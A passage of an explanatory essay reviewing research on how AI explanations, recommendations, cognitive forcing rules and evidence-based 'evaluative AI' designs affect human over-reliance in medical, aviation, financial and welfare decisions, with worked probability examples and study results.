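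However, asking GPT-4 to explain its steps also changed its advice. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and on 15 when it gave the standard answer, a difference of five percentage points. Better advice could explain much of the doctors' gain. That gain also became statistically uncertain once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, such as their experience. A fairer test would keep the diagnoses the same and vary only the reasons.

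### Why accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If the advice is usually right, accepting more of it will raise people's accuracy even if they don't spot more errors. To learn whether explanations help people spot errors, researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

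Xu and colleagues tested this with 623 people who had no medical training. Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole, and the AI was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with working alone.

| Shown with the diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
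|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Highlighted regions | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Reasons from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each explanation that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would choose written reasons, which scored highest, even though people given them were worst at resisting the AI's errors.

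Whether showing written reasons is a good choice depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no explanation, written reasons raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the reasons would lower overall accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Showing reasons could also be a bad choice with a much better AI if its few errors were missed cancers.

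The written reasons were misleading because they overstated ambiguous features. They rarely mentioned features that weren't there. When the classifier called an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed to its shape, colours and border, which were somewhat irregular. To someone without training, this explanation looked much like one for a correct diagnosis.

Doctors may be harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who typed in their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. They report that doctors who saw written reasons benefited whether or not the AI was right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the published version of the study, reports that doctors gained 17.7% with written reasons and 25.8% with the prediction alone. That difference could be due to chance,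 but the reasons made doctors' confidence a better indicator of whether their diagnoses were right.

Training probably helps, since a doctor can compare "irregular border" with the photograph. But the doctors' task was very hard. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could change few right answers into wrong ones. The lay participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own, which left many more right answers that wrong advice could change. Comparing the two results is therefore a poor way to measure how much training protects people.

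Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who come to the doctor already convinced of a wrong diagnosis by an AI's polished explanation. The doctor then has to diagnose the patient and also persuade them that the AI's answer is wrong.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied the psychology behind this kind of over-reliance. They asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000 and gave them advice from an AI that was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations of the advice. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. People with either of these attitudes were more likely to drop a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But among people who viewed the AI's competence and responsibility similarly, those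 who found it more transparent made fewer such mistakes.

This evidence against explanations is weaker than it may seem. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned people to see explanations, but they could only measure how transparent people found the AI. People who already trusted it may have called it clear for that reason. The correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The skin experiment is better evidence that written reasons can cause over-reliance, because it directly compared randomly assigned explanations.

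### When an explanation is worth checking

People often don't read explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered once, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation didn't follow it.

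The hidden instruction makes the problem look worse than it is. The researchers thought they had hidden it too well, and they had put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. People can reasonably skip the reasons for something they already believe, but then any error they share with the AI is likely to go uncorrected.

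When the AI disagreed with people, longer explanations were more persuasive but not always more informative. Among people with no AI experience, those who saw written explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they rejected nearly half of the right advice. The researchers didn't test these subgroup differences statistically.

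Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to check an AI's explanation. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the exit. A large maze is hard to solve, but if the explanation marks a path, it is easy to see whether that path runs into a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when checking was much easier than solving.

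Suppose again that being right instead of wrong is worth 10 units, and that the AI is wrong in one case out of five.

- **Solving the problem alone** takes 3 units of effort and catches every error. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so it isn't worth the effort.
- **Checking a useful explanation** takes 0.5 units and reveals half of the errors. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 unit, so it is worth the effort.
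- **Checking an uninformative explanation** reveals no errors, because it looks just as good when the AI is wrong. The benefit is zero, however easy it is to read.

The calculation also implies that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 50, the useful explanation is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 units, less than the effort of checking it. It is then sensible for the person to ignore the explanation, but an organisation that relies on that person to catch rare, serious errors may miss them.

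Most explanations of a diagnosis are harder to check than a path through a maze. A doctor can read a list of how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis in seconds, but judging whether those contributions make medical sense takes much of the skill needed for the diagnosis itself. A quotation from the patient's record is easier to check because the doctor can look it up, though the doctor would still have to judge whether it supports the diagnosis.

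Effort can't fully explain this, though. In the skin experiment, lay people who saw written reasons followed more wrong advice than those who saw none. If they had ignored the reasons, they would have done as well as the other group. The reasons must have influenced them, even if only by giving the impression that the AI had some basis for its advice.

### Making people think first

Designers can also change when and how people see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing rules on people who were replacing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. One rule made people wait for the recommendation, another let them choose whether to see it, and the third asked for their own answer first. The rules reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. People who enjoy effortful thinking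 benefited more, so the users who most need a forcing rule may benefit less from it.

Studies since then have found mixed results from asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In the skin experiments, Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and doctors did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before giving their own answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a resulting suggestion that users commit to a hypothesis before they see the AI's output.

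Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite with the student task. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion were more likely to end up agreeing with its errors than people who saw it at once, with odds about 1.6 times as high. The study had 298 participants, about half in each group, and the AI was wrong on four of the 15 students. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, although they raised stated trust in the AI among people who answered first and slightly lowered it among the rest.

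The answer-first groups match two groups in the 2025 paper in size and design, so the two papers probably share data. They shouldn't count as independent evidence that explanations help little with this task.

It isn't clear why answering first made things worse. A first answer can protect someone only if it differs from the AI's error. In Spillner and colleagues' 2025 data, when the AI agreed with people's first answer, they changed it in only 0.68% of cases. This explains why answering first might not help, but not why it would do harm. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to another view. The participants had no real students to help and no financial incentive to be accurate, so professionals may behave differently.

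People may give up a right answer when an AI suggests a wrong one. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had given. They did this before seeing any explanation, so persuasive explanations can't have been the cause.

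Participants then received one of six kinds of extra support. Some answered questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect, and others entered how confident they were. Neither kind of support significantly improved accuracy, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra mental effort interfered. However, with only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

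Forcing rules also slow people down. In the 2026 student study, people who had to answer first took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the others. In a busy clinic, taking nearly a fifth longer over every case could mean seeing fewer patients. In the 2025 data, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up, so forcing rules may also lead people to reject good advice.

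To limit these drawbacks, Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people for a first answer only when the AI is unsure. This would save time on easy cases, but people would again miss the AI's confident errors. Hatherley and colleagues mention other options, such as a 30-second wait or several recommendations instead of one. A wait gives people time to think but no new information about the case, so it is unlikely to help a novice who can't yet tell a melanoma from a mole.

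## How can a system support a decision without recommending one?

Evaluative AI gives people evidence about the case without recommending a decision, which could help a novice more than a 30-second wait. Miller explains the idea with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it and any other option you raise, but never tells you what to choose.

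Only three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence for Prudence's approach, because the story portrays Bluster as overconfident and people don't always decide better with the help they like best. Miller's main arguments are about control and how people reason.

### Why leave out the recommendation?

An explained recommendation mostly helps with the option that the software has picked. Suppose a tool recommends "melanoma" to a doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. A contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?", would list the evidence for melanoma and against the carcinoma, but not the evidence for the carcinoma or against melanoma. The doctor can still choose either diagnosis, but the software has determined which one she gets help with. This is how Miller thinks recommendations take control from people.

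In the aviation study, 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

Miller also argues that recommendations don't fit how people work out what is going on. The philosopher Charles Peirce described abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of hypotheses that would explain it and judges how plausible each one is. Gary Klein and colleagues found that experienced decision makers use intuition to reach a few likely explanations, then look for evidence on each in turn. Evaluative AI supplies evidence at this second stage. In Miller's mock-up, a spot's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

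Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

That finding supports showing people the evidence against an answer more than withholding the answer. A tool could recommend "basal cell carcinoma" and still list the itching and the asymmetric shape as evidence against it. Miller objects that such tools typically leave this evidence out, and that a single recommendation makes people fixate on it. Designers could add the missing evidence, but fixation is harder to prevent, so the case for removing the recommendation depends on how strongly people fixate.

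The argument from reasoning also applies better to experts than to novices, who may have no good first guess to test. For this reason, Miller allows the software to suggest several options, as long as it doesn't single one out.

Miller proposes evaluative AI only for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, when an accountable person has time to explore the options. These conditions hold for a dermatologist deciding whether to cut out a suspicious spot, but not for a service that sorts thousands of photographs a day.

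Miller also admits two weaknesses. People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and comparing several options takes more effort than checking one. In response to the first, Miller predicts that people will engage more with a tool that they control and that follows their own way of thinking. Miller still expects many people to choose the easier kind of help, even if they make worse decisions with it.

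### How to measure evidence

EvaSkan, the skin cancer tool, measures evidence with a quantity called weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about it decades ago, and David Alvarez Melis and colleagues applied it to explaining AI models in 2021. For a hypothesis h, such as melanoma, and a feature x, such as an irregular border, it is

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

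P(x | h) is the probability of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true, and P(x | not h) is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is positive when the feature supports the hypothesis, negative when the feature counts against the hypothesis, and zero when the feature makes no difference.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the hypothesis once someone has seen the feature:

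P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

P(not h | x) = P(x | not h) × P(not h) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x) and leaves a simple relation between odds:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence is the amount that the feature adds to the log odds.

Suppose 10% of the suspicious spots at a clinic are melanomas, so the odds are 1 to 9. An irregular border is four times as common in melanomas as in other spots, and an even colour is half as common. In base-2 logarithms, the border has a weight of +2 and the colour a weight of −1. The total is +1, so the evidence doubles the odds. They become 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

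At a second clinic, which sees more worrying cases, 40% of spots are melanomas. The odds start at 2 to 3, and the same evidence doubles them to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

### What a doctor can do with a list of evidence

A doctor at the second clinic can combine the listed evidence with what she knows about her own patients, which she cannot do with a bare diagnosis. Suppose a tool built for the first clinic displays "benign" whenever melanoma is less likely than not. It would display "benign" for this spot. From that word alone, the doctor at the second clinic could infer only that the evidence multiplied the odds of melanoma by less than nine. With her starting odds of 2 to 3, the probability of melanoma could be anything up to 86%.

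The tool could solve this problem without a list by showing both its 18% and the 10% it started from. The doctor could then work out that the evidence had doubled the odds and apply this to her own clinic. But a list also lets her remove an item she can see is wrong. If a stray hair made a smooth border look irregular, she can ignore the border and keep the colour.

| Evidence counted | First clinic | Second clinic |
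|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| Irregular border only | 31% | 73% |
| Irregular border and even colour | 18% | 57% |
| Even colour only | 5% | 25% |

Unlike subtracting a SHAP credit, removing a weight of evidence gives the right answer here, because the example treats the two features as independent. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, also assume independence in their model, and they describe a person's judgement as a multiplier on each weight. A doctor who sees that dense hair has a large weight can remove it by setting its multiplier to zero.

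Features are often not independent. An asymmetric spot, for example, is likely to also have an irregular border. If each feature has a likelihood ratio of 4 but both reflect the same irregular growth, the second adds nothing new. Counting both raises the probability at the first clinic to 64%, when the correct figure is 31%. The doctor can miss this error when the features are listed as separate items.

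The likelihood ratios may also differ between clinics. "Not melanoma" covers every other diagnosis, so its probabilities depend on which other spots the clinic sees. Suppose 80% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 10% of ordinary moles and 50% of unusual but benign spots. If a quarter of the benign spots are unusual, 20% of all benign spots have an irregular border, which gives the ratio of 4. If three quarters are unusual, 40% have an irregular border and the ratio falls to 2. The border and the colour would then cancel out, and the doctor at the second clinic should keep the estimated probability of melanoma at 40% instead of raising it to 57%.

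She could also count the border twice without noticing. If family doctors refer patients to her because their spots have irregular borders, the border is already part of the reason 40% of her cases are melanomas.

Le and colleagues point out that software can turn the weights back into a recommendation. If every hypothesis is equally likely beforehand, the model's choice is the one with the highest total, so a user of an evaluative AI tool can find out what it would have recommended by adding up the numbers for each diagnosis. EvaSkan slows this down by showing one diagnosis at a time.

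The totals would also be a poor guide if some diagnoses were much more common than others. Le and colleagues trained EvaSkan's models on 1,000 images of each of the seven diagnoses, so melanoma made up one image in seven. A doctor has to supply the real proportion for her own patients.

Evidence is useful only if the doctor understands what it refers to. One version of EvaSkan names its features from a list of 12 medical terms, such as "regular pigmentation". Another finds unnamed features and labels them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". It outlines each one on the photograph and shows five other images that contain something similar. This version can pick up patterns that nobody thought to label, but the doctor has to guess what the images have in common before she can tell whether the feature matters.

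### Helping with the hardest part of a decision

Collecting the information for a decision can be harder than weighing hypotheses. Pilots who have to divert a flight usually know what makes an airport suitable, but they have to gather weather reports, runway data and fuel figures from several places, sometimes with little time. Thirty of the 32 pilots in the aviation study said the greatest benefit of the new system was having this information in one table, which even the version without AI provided.

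Zhang and colleagues based the idea of process-oriented support on this finding. Designers first study how people make a particular decision and where they struggle, then use AI to help at those points. The system doesn't have to give a recommendation, but if it does, it should do so near the end, when the recommendation can confirm or challenge the person's existing plan. The user should also be able to adjust the system, for example by changing its criteria or hiding an airport they have ruled out.

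One pilot in the study described how people already do this in the cockpit. A captain who names a favourite airport and asks for objections will probably hear none, so a good captain lets the first officer speak first.

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that pilots start preparing for a diversion long before they need one. Interviews with eight pilots showed that they keep track of the conditions around them and always have a plan B. The mediating system in the later study supports this by marking possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight.

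In an emergency, the pilot selects its type and the system adjusts its hints. A crosswind of 16 knots may not matter on a normal flight but could be dangerous after an engine failure, so the system now highlights it and puts a black border around the new warning. The table stays in the order the pilot chose, or lists the nearest airports first.

This partly gets around Miller's condition that people need time to explore. A pilot who has already chosen Casablanca for any urgent problem over the sea has explored the options before the emergency. The preparation is less useful if the emergency changes what matters, or if the pilot forgets the plan while dealing with a failed engine.

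**Regions to examine.** *Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) describes a tool that directs pathologists to possible tumours in a huge image without showing how it classified them.

The designers set the tool to miss as little as possible, even though this means marking many harmless regions, because the pathologist can quickly dismiss a harmless region but may never look at an unmarked one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain a tumour and the tool marks it in 99% of those. If the pathologist checks every marked region and makes no mistakes, 802 images will appear clear and two of them will contain a tumour, so the risk that a seemingly clear image contains one is about 0.25%. If the tool marked only 90% of tumours, that risk would be 2.4%.

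The tool in effect classifies every region it leaves unmarked as free of tumour. A pathologist who examines only the marked regions relies completely on that classification, so the design is safe only if the tool almost never misses a tumour.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and the standard blood culture takes at least eight hours to give a result, so doctors have to decide with much of the information missing. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six clinicians whose hospital already had software that calculated a risk score and raised an alarm. An emergency physician said the score was usually correct but not useful, because she wanted to know which tests to order and when.

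SepsisLab predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and ranks the missing laboratory tests by how much each would reduce the prediction's uncertainty.

1. The software fills in the missing test results with plausible values, many times over, and runs the model each time. The spread of the predictions is the current uncertainty.
2. It picks one missing test and imagines a possible result.
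3. It fills in the remaining gaps as before and measures the new spread.
4. It repeats this for 500 possible results of the same test and averages the spreads.
5. It does the same for every other missing test and puts the test with the lowest average first.

Suppose the predictions spread over 12 percentage points. Knowing the patient's lactate level would reduce that spread to 5 points on average, and knowing the white blood cell count would reduce it to 9, so lactate ranks first. The doctor can click on a test to preview its likely effect, or on several to see their combined effect.

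Zhang and colleagues tried the method on old hospital records. They scored how well the model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.79 with no laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. With only the 9.6% of results that the method selected, it scored 0.89. A few well-chosen tests can therefore be nearly as useful to the model as the full set, which matters when each test takes time and money.

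SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they would reduce the model's uncertainty, but reducing it doesn't always help the doctor decide. If every likely result of a test would leave the risk high enough to start antibiotics, the test won't change the treatment. The ranking would be more useful if it also reflected what the doctor would do with each result.

SepsisLab still displays a risk score, and ranking the tests is a kind of recommendation. The doctor gets advice on which tests to order but makes the diagnosis herself. She can check this advice more easily than a diagnosis, since she knows what each test measures.

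### A short list of options

Software can also narrow the options without choosing between them. Miller suggests showing every option whose probability is within a certain distance of the most likely one's, perhaps without displaying the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to basal cell carcinoma, 35% to melanoma and 15% to actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). With a limit of 30 percentage points, the list would include these three and leave out the other four diagnoses.

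A doctor who sees three names has less reason to fixate on one. Leaving out the probabilities strengthens this effect, but it also makes a 40% option look the same as a 15% one. When the model is confident, the rule produces a list with one name, which amounts to a recommendation.

Choosing options only by probability can also be dangerous. If basal cell carcinoma had a probability of 80% and melanoma 5%, melanoma would drop off the list, though a careful doctor would want to rule it out because missing it could be fatal. A better rule would keep an unlikely option on the list when overlooking it would do great harm. Somebody would then have to decide how much harm justifies keeping an option, and Miller's framework offers no help with such judgements.

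Miller also suggests the reverse arrangement. The doctor explores all seven diagnoses and picks one, and the software intervenes only if it strongly disagrees, prompting her to consider its most likely answers. This protects her first judgement, but it brings back a recommendation in the cases where she has to decide whether she or the software is wrong.

### Assistants that ask questions and argue

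Language models can respond to a person's reasons, which earlier software could rarely do. Zhang and Reicherts describe a chatbot for experienced investors, who often struggle to stick to their strategy when the market moves. Before an investor bought a stock, the chatbot asked questions that made them rethink the purchase. It followed fixed rules, so some questions had little to do with what the investor was considering.

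Their later tool, ExtendAI, uses a language model to avoid this problem. The user writes an investment plan and the reasons for it, and the model adds comments to the text, pointing out risks or factors that the plan overlooks. Someone who plans to put everything into technology funds might see a comment about what would happen if the whole sector fell.

ExtendAI can only improve an existing plan, so a beginner without one gets little from it. Some people in the study found that a tool that recommended funds gave them more new ideas. Writing out a plan also takes effort. Some users found that this helped them think, while others wanted to enter their trades by hand and write only the reasons.

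In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) go further and let the person and the AI argue about the case. Their example is predicting whether a university will admit an applicant, based on grades, test scores, recommendation letters and other attributes. The discussion has four stages.

1. The user enters how much each attribute raises or lowers the applicant's chances, and the AI shows its own figures. The user might put −5 percentage points for the applicant's grades where the AI has +13.
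2. The system lines up the two sets of figures and shows where they differ.
3. The user and the AI discuss the differences one attribute at a time, with reasons.
4. Either can change its figures, and the user makes the final decision.

A simple statistical model produces the AI's figures, and a language model handles the conversation. The statistical model was trained on artificial profiles based on published statistics about applicants to an American public university. Ma and colleagues separated the two jobs so that the language model could draw on the statistical model and its data, and would be less likely to make up evidence.

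Discussing each attribute lets people contribute knowledge that the statistical model can't use. One participant in an early trial argued that engineering is so difficult that any average above 3.5 is a success. The model was linear and added the effects of grades and subject separately, so it couldn't treat the same grades as more impressive in a harder subject. A system that only let the participant accept or reject a recommendation to admit would not have captured this point.

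Ma and colleagues call these figures weight of evidence too, but the AI's figures are SHAP credits for the model's prediction, in percentage points. A user therefore can't combine them with local odds the way the doctor combined likelihood ratios with her clinic's 40%.

The AI also adjusts its figures partly based on how well the user argues. A language model scores each argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. Someone who argues well for a mistaken view could therefore shift the AI's figures toward that view. If the AI then agrees with the user, the user may take this as independent confirmation, although its figures partly reflect the user's argument.

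Unlike Prudence, this system produces its own judgement from the start. It is still a mediating design because it breaks the judgement into parts while the person is deciding, but people could still defer to the AI on each attribute in turn. Ma and colleagues recommend it for cases that are difficult for both people and AI. When either is nearly always right, a long discussion wastes time.

### Putting a fixed model between the language model and its answer

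Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, also uses the word "mediation", but for a process inside the machine. In the proposed Glassbox Framework, a language model would read the documents and a Bayesian network would do the reasoning, so that the language model doesn't reach a conclusion by itself.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the facts that matter to a decision. Arrows show which facts affect which others, and probabilities show how strongly. Experts would draw it up before the system handled any cases, and an institution would have to approve any change. Leonelli's example is a claim for a welfare benefit, where eligibility depends on the applicant's employment, income, residence and past contributions. An arrow also runs from employment to income, because people without a job are less likely to have regular earnings.

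Suppose the language model reads an applicant's file and reports that the person is clearly unemployed but may have a regular income. The network flags this as an unlikely combination, so the system sends the language model back to check bank statements and contracts. Once the language model has settled the question, the network calculates the probability that the applicant is eligible. The system records every step.

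Leonelli wants the language model's findings to enter the network as likelihood ratios instead of established facts. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1 to 9 that an unemployed applicant has a regular income, and the file contains wording that is three times as likely to appear if the applicant has one as if not. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the software had recorded "has income", the probability would have jumped to 100%, and the applicant could have lost the benefit because of one misreading.

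This design differs from the others because it structures the machine's reasoning but may not help the official reason. The official could still receive a finished answer, such as "eligible, 87%", and approve it without thinking. The main advantage is that an applicant who loses can challenge the decision by pointing to the contribution record and arguing that the system got it wrong, whereas an explanation produced afterwards might not mention what decided the case.

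Leonelli's figures show how useful this could be. The example gives a probability of 0.91 that the applicant is unemployed, 0.97 for residence, 0.88 for contributions, 0.83 for having no income, and 0.87 for being eligible. If the law requires all four conditions, the probability of eligibility can't be higher than 0.83, because nobody can be more likely to meet every condition than to meet the least certain one. Either the network allows some people to qualify without meeting all four, or it contains a mistake. An official who saw only "eligible, 87%" would have no reason to question the figure.

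Nobody has built the system, and Leonelli says its central problem, getting software to translate ordinary language into the network's fixed categories, is unsolved. Applicants can describe unemployment in many ways, and the same phrase can mean different things in different files. "Helping out at my brother's shop" might be a job, a favour or a source of income. Some ideas that matter in law may not fit any category.

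The likelihood ratios are also a problem. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word in a text, which is different from the probability of finding that wording in the file of someone who has a job. Leonelli knows of no reliable way to derive the second probability from the first, so the factor of three in the example would have no sound basis.

A bad translation would be hard to notice, because the network's reasoning could be correct even if the language model had given it the wrong facts. The experts could also draw the network wrongly. Either error would produce an orderly record that leads to the wrong decision, and Leonelli warns that officials might trust that record more than a language model's bare answer.

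## Do people decide better with evidence than with a recommendation?

The Glassbox Framework has not been built, but researchers have tested simpler mediating designs on people. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported that people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation. Later experiments gave people evidence for and against every option. Their results conflict, partly because some researchers counted how often people repeated the AI's mistakes and others measured accuracy over all cases.

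### Following the AI when it is wrong

Le and colleagues, who also built EvaSkan, asked 302 members of the public whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high sale price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. A simple statistical model calculated the weight of evidence, which is how far each fact shifts the odds of a given price. Participants saw one of three displays:

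- **Recommendation:** the model's answer, with the evidence for and against it.
- **Unlabelled evidence:** the same evidence, but without the answer, so people didn't know which price it concerned.
- **Evidence on every option:** the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer.

Each person judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose them so that the model was wrong on six. Anyone who always followed the model would have got only six right, and the £2 bonus required nine.

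| Display | Over-reliance (same answer as the model when it was wrong) | Under-reliance (different answer when it was right) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 74% | 18% |
| Unlabelled evidence | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on every option | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every option repeated far fewer of the model's mistakes (over-reliance) than people who saw a recommendation, and departed from its right answers (under-reliance) only slightly more often. Evidence that wasn't labelled with the option it supported cut over-reliance just as much but more than doubled under-reliance. People found this unlabelled evidence hard to interpret and often judged the house by its features alone, so they needed the labels even when the model's answer was hidden.

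The people behind the 53% never saw the model's answer, so this is not over-reliance in the ordinary sense. Some of them would have made the same mistake without help. Le and colleagues had no unaided group, so they couldn't tell how many mistakes the evidence caused and how many came from houses that would mislead anyone.

In a second experiment, another 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those with evidence on every option mentioned it more often than the others did, and some noticed that two prices had almost equally strong support. A single recommendation doesn't show that kind of uncertainty. But the evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it entirely favoured a medium price and was strongly against a high one, and everyone chose medium even though the right answer was high.

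Professional pilots also followed bad advice. Zhang and colleagues divided 32 pilots into four groups of eight. One group had a table of airports with no AI. A second had the same table with recommendations, a third had it with coloured hints about possible problems, and a fourth had it with hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

One scenario tested whether pilots would overlook something the system had left out. A flight from Egypt is about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes Hamburg's airport. The system's top recommendation is Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg also have to divert, and Hanover filled up in the real incident the scenario was based on. The system didn't consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything missing from the table.

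| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group given recommendations alone did reliably worse than the group given the plain table (p = 0.02). With eight pilots per group, the experiment can't show that hints are safer than recommendations. If the two were equally risky, a difference at least this large in favour of hints would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

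In the group given only recommendations, the two pilots who avoided Hanover had both ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that people notice what a system has missed when they reason from the situation instead of from the system's answer. Hints could also distort that reasoning. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the mark hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe.

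### How accuracy changes

Counting wrong answers that people followed ignores the right answers they rejected. It also ignores confidence, which matters because a doctor who is unsure may order another test. The Brier score takes both into account:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Someone who is 80% sure scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and saying "50%" every time gives 0.25.

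In the house price experiment, the average score was 0.27 with evidence on every option, 0.29 with a recommendation and 0.30 with unlabelled evidence. Evidence on every option was reliably better than the other two, but only slightly. All three groups did worse than a person who was one-third sure of every answer and right a third of the time, who would have scored 0.22. The groups were therefore more confident than their accuracy justified, which isn't surprising when half of what the model supplied pointed to the wrong price.

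Few organisations would use a model that is wrong half the time. Le and colleagues didn't estimate the results for a better one, but their reliance rates allow a rough calculation. It assumes that people would rely on a better model exactly as they did on this one, and that everyone who departed from a wrong answer found the right one. The second assumption favours evidence, because with three prices some people will have swapped one wrong answer for another.

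| Model is right | People right with a recommendation | People right with evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 54% | 61% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% |
| 76% | 69% | 69% |
| 90% | 77% | 73% |

On these assumptions, people decide better with a recommendation than with evidence when the model is right more than about 76% of the time. If only half of those who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, that threshold falls to about 61%.

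The real break-even point could be different. Nobody told the participants how often the model was right, and people who learned that it was right nine times out of ten would probably follow it more often. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested evidence with a better model and found no benefit. 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about a person, such as age, education and number of sick days, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool and had a Brier score of 0.178.

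| Help | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Model's estimate | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance (p = 0.154, after correcting for multiple hypotheses). The designs may still differ in quality, because four cases per person make each score very noisy. The group that had to ask for evidence did worst, although Kornowicz had predicted it would do best. The most direct test of leaving out a recommendation compares the two groups that always saw the evidence. Those who also saw the model's estimate scored 0.201, and those who didn't scored 0.185, a gap too small to mean much.

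Evidence on request may have done so little partly because many people didn't open all of it. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group (63%) opened both sides of the evidence for all four cases. Miller had predicted that people would engage more with a tool they controlled. This result counts against that, at least for paid volunteers guessing strangers' incomes.

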